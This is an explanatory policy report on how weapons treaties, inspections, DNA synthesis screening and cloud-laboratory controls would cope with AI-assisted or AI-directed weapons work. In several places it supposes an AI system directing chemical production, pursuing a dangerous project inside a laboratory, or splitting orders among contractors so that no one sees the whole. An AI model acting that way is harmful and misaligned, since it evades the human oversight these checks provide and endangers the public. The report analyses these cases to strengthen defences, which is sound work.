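Criminal law applies to making a chemical or biological weapon even when there is no export to license. The treaties on these weapons require member states to outlaw them within their own borders, whatever help the maker had. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing the work. Treaty inspectors, intelligence services and the companies that sell materials or laboratory time might notice it, but each usually sees only part of a project.

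### Chemical weapons: a broad ban and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It counts a toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Members may not develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. These rules apply regardless of who designed the chemical or directed the work. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* concludes that using AI for any of the banned activities would in principle break the treaty's first article.

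If an AI system had people make a toxic chemical, the chemical would arguably fit the definition even if no human wanted a weapon, provided that none of the people who made it intended it for a permitted purpose. No tribunal appears to have considered this point, and a criminal conviction would normally still require a person with a guilty state of mind.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention depend much more on a list than the ban itself does. The treaty's three schedules name individual chemicals and chemical families. Governments must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) any plants that handle these chemicals above certain amounts, and the OPCW sends inspectors. The inspectors also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. A new agent is illegal as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon, but the specific duties to declare it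 begin only after member states add it to a schedule.

The schedules can take a long time to update. In March 2018, attackers in England used a Novichok nerve agent, which the schedules did not yet name, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The attack still broke the ban. Member states agreed to list Novichok agents in November 2019, more than 20 months after the attack, and the change took effect in June 2020. Modern Diplomacy understates the delay as almost 17 months. AI systems that quickly propose new toxic chemicals could leave the schedules further behind, although somebody would still have to make the chemicals.

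The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of 15 experts from 14 states, recommends that the organisation use AI to look for dangerous chemicals that the schedules miss. It also proposes software to turn states' declarations into searchable data, with people checking the results, and suggests that AI could pick out anomalies in the declarations. These tools could help inspectors choose which declared plants to examine closely, but they would not help them find a rented workshop that nobody had declared.

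If an AI system directed production at a declared plant, inspectors would find much the same stocks, records and chemical traces as under human managers. For other sites, a member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" on another member's territory, though none has ever done so. The state would first need grounds for suspicion, and AI direction could remove some of the usual signs, such as the recruitment of specialists. The expert group accepts that a reduced need for human expertise, combined with remote access to laboratories, could change the traditional signs of chemical weapons work.

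The group also states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and none of its 16 recommendations is to amend the treaty. Adding chemicals to the schedules faster would be more practical than Modern Diplomacy's proposal to extend the treaty to AI design tools. Software would be much harder for inspectors to locate and count than chemical stocks, and the treaty already bans using it to develop weapons.

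Member states also want to use AI, which may make them less willing to support controls. In a September 2025 note, the OPCW (2025) recalled that its 2024 conference in Rabat had stressed that every region needs to benefit from AI. The director-general told the organisation's scientific advisers in 2025 that AI remained a priority but that they should keep a broad perspective, according to the OPCW (2025) record of their meeting.

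### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no list of agents, so it would cover a newly designed organism without an amendment.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. States spent years negotiating one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Members are supposed to exchange annual reports on relevant laboratories and activities, but many governments do not submit them and nobody verifies them. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged attack, but not production alone.

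The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention when it ran the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. The treaty neither stopped nor exposed a very large programme run by people, so there is little reason to expect it to expose a smaller one run by an AI system.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI could help by telling engineered organisms from natural ones and finding suspicious patterns in equipment purchases, for example. They warn that these methods would also show rivals how detection works. Any such system would need data that the treaty does not oblige governments or companies to provide. Its operators would also need the right to visit suspicious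 sites, because unusual purchases can be innocent.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no scientific advisory body like the OPCW's in February 2024, when IAP, a global network of science academies, held a trial meeting of such a body in Trieste. The 38 experts, from 32 countries, chose AI as their subject. Their advice, which had no official standing, called for continuous review of AI trends relevant to the treaty.

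### Nuclear weapons: following the material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, or to seek help in making them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help. A non-nuclear member that used an AI system instead of foreign bomb designers would still break its promise if it made a weapon.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance mainly by tracking nuclear material. A state declares what it has, and the inspectors measure it and compare the results with the state's records. They use seals, cameras and environmental samples to detect material that somebody has moved or not declared. These safeguards would work much the same way if an AI system were directing a secret project, because the project would still need enriched uranium or plutonium.

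IAEA inspectors would be much less likely to notice an AI system designing a weapon on a computer, because they have little authority to look for design work that involves no nuclear material. The IAEA times its inspections partly according to how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. If AI shortened this work, governments would have less time to respond to a diversion unless inspections became more frequent.

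India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Military material in the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes is largely outside IAEA inspection. The treaty binds only states, so keeping material from a small terrorist group depends on guards, national criminal law, other agreements and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Most of the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use also fall outside nuclear safeguards, and the IAEA's code of conduct on securing them is not legally binding.

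### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening, the checking of DNA and RNA orders, is biology's closest equivalent to a control on nuclear material. A customer sends a sequence to a supplier, which makes the physical molecule. Suppliers that screen use software to look for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and they check the customer's identity and legitimacy. If the software flags an order, staff can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it.

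Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. AI design software can make screening harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a possible defence, which Google DeepMind has developed as a proof of concept. It watermarks AI-generated protein designs, without impairing the proteins, so that suppliers can recognise them.

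Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common method, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first US government guidance, also voluntary, to 2010.

In 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) under President Biden issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. It required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

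The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy will take full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers will then have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from approved suppliers. These suppliers will have to screen all orders above a short minimum length with software that NIST has verified. They will also have to check who their customers are, report any flagged order to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years.

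The main advance is that the government will check suppliers instead of relying on them to vouch for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will write the standards and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

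But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, since many serve both customers the policy covers and customers it doesn't. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in Science. In the same report, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts NIST will have enough money for the work. A future president could also withdraw the policy.

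Two bills in Congress could close the gap in coverage, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), was introduced in January 2026 and would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules on checking orders and customers. Suppliers would face audits and unannounced tests, with penalties for violations of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. If either bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

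The British government relies on its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which suppliers have no legal duty to follow. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to them.

American screening rules could influence foreign suppliers before their own governments act. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if suppliers must screen orders to sell in the United States, many foreign companies may adopt screening without a treaty. This is plausible for companies that want American customers, but those that sell only in their own countries would have no reason to change.

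### Laboratories, contractors and desktop printers

A group that could not do the physical work itself might have an AI system hire a cloud laboratory, whose staff and machines would handle all the materials. The OPCW's expert group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. The expert group notes that governments that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may see only part of the activity, because the customer does not have to buy either. The provider can see much more, including the instructions, materials and results.

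The expert group therefore points to controls inside the provider's software, such as checks on who may open an account, what experiments they may submit and what records the system keeps. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general rule requiring cloud laboratories to screen customers and experiments in the way the new American policy requires of DNA suppliers. Such a rule would be easier to introduce while there are still few providers.

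The group also suggests that the OPCW list signs of misuse, which might include unusual patterns of questions and rapid work on new precursors. AI agents doing legitimate research could produce similar signs. In OpenAI's project with Ginkgo, for example, GPT-5 designed hundreds of trays of experiments in six rounds. A cloud laboratory that treated speed alone as suspicious would investigate many harmless customers, so it would also have to consider what they were making.

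Contract manufacturers make chemicals, biological products or components for customers without their own plants. Their staff may recognise a dangerous product and refuse to make it, but if an AI system divided a project among several companies, each might see only a harmless part. For DNA, the Senate bill proposes a system meant to let suppliers recognise related orders at different companies while protecting customers' privacy. A similar system for other contractors would be difficult to set up because of commercial secrecy and the much greater variety of their products.

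Desktop DNA printers let a laboratory make sequences without ordering from a supplier. Under the new policy, approved machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This control applies at the point of production, even if an AI system is sending the instructions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to.

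### When the customer is an AI agent

Customer checks are designed for people and institutions. An AI agent can fill in an order form, but it has no legal identity and no court can punish it. To establish who is responsible for the order, the supplier needs to find out which institution holds the account, who gave the agent permission to buy and who will receive the product. The Senate bill would make suppliers verify the "identity and legitimacy" of customers, but it does not mention AI agents.

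A good identity check might still expose a malicious person using an agent to place an order. A written explanation of the order's purpose would be weaker evidence than before, because an agent can write a convincing one. The supplier could instead ask the institution's biosafety officer to confirm a flagged order.

If the agent itself is pursuing something dangerous inside a respectable laboratory, the supplier will find an honest customer with a good record, so screening the sequence would matter more than screening the customer. Universities could also prevent agents from buying biological materials without a named scientist's approval. The new policy gives them a reason to, since a single violation can affect the whole institution.

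A scientist's approval is a weak safeguard if the scientist accepts whatever the agent proposes. A supplier could test for this by phoning the scientist to ask what a flagged order is for. In a project that met the definition of independent direction, the people involved might be unable to answer technical questions without the AI system. If they could not explain the order, that would not prove bad intent, but the supplier would be justified in holding the order until somebody explained it.

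### Should governments control materials or models?

Every weapon requires materials, so a government might get more protection from controlling those than from controlling AI models. People can copy an open-weight model within hours, but they have to physically make or obtain plutonium or a live virus. Screening a DNA order works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a hosted model or an open-weight model without safeguards, and it does not depend on testers correctly judging what a model can do.

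Some AI developers support stronger physical controls. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed in June. These executives have an interest in stricter DNA checks, which could reduce the pressure for limits on their models. But leaders of American synthetic DNA companies, which would have to carry out the checks, also signed. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would help responsible suppliers, because competitors that refused to screen would lose access to the American market.

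State programmes are the most serious exception. National controls cannot restrain the government that runs them, because a state can make its own DNA, build its own laboratories and exempt its own factories from licensing. Outsiders therefore have to rely on international inspection and intelligence. Inspectors have some chance of detecting a nuclear or chemical programme, but there is no inspectorate for biological weapons. Controls on AI models may not restrain a state either, since it can use open-weight models or train its own.

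Coverage is also uneven. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. It wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or desktop DNA printers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to companies that screen, just meeting both targets would leave about 28% of all companies either not screening or failing the test (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). The share of companies that screen could also differ greatly from the share of orders screened, because a few large suppliers may handle most of the trade.

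Screening does not cover every way of obtaining a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall notes that people can alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

Many of the other inputs for weapons are ordinary goods, which considerably weakens physical controls. Suppose a group must make four purchases for a weapons project, and each supplier independently has a 30% chance of noticing something wrong. The chance that at least one notices is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). If three of the purchases are ordinary goods whose suppliers each have only a 1% chance of noticing, the overall chance falls to 32%. If the group used a hosted model whose developer had a 50% chance of recognising the project from its requests, the chance of detection would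 rise to 66%. If it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the chance would stay at 32%.

The developer could add so much because it might see the whole plan, while each supplier sees one order, and because it might notice the project before anyone had bought anything. Meanwhile, the physical obstacles may become easier to overcome. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation among the developments giving more people access to capabilities once limited to state programmes. *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls DNA synthesis controls and export controls the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch, but warns that the authorities lack the information and enforcement capacity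 to keep up.

The case for putting physical controls first is strongest for nuclear weapons, because fissile material is rare and inspectors already track much of it. The case is also strong for radiological weapons wherever states guard their radioactive sources well. For chemical and biological weapons, governments need controls on materials, but those controls have large enough gaps that monitoring hosted AI models could add considerable protection. Physical controls would do least against small autonomous weapons, which people can build largely from shop-bought parts.
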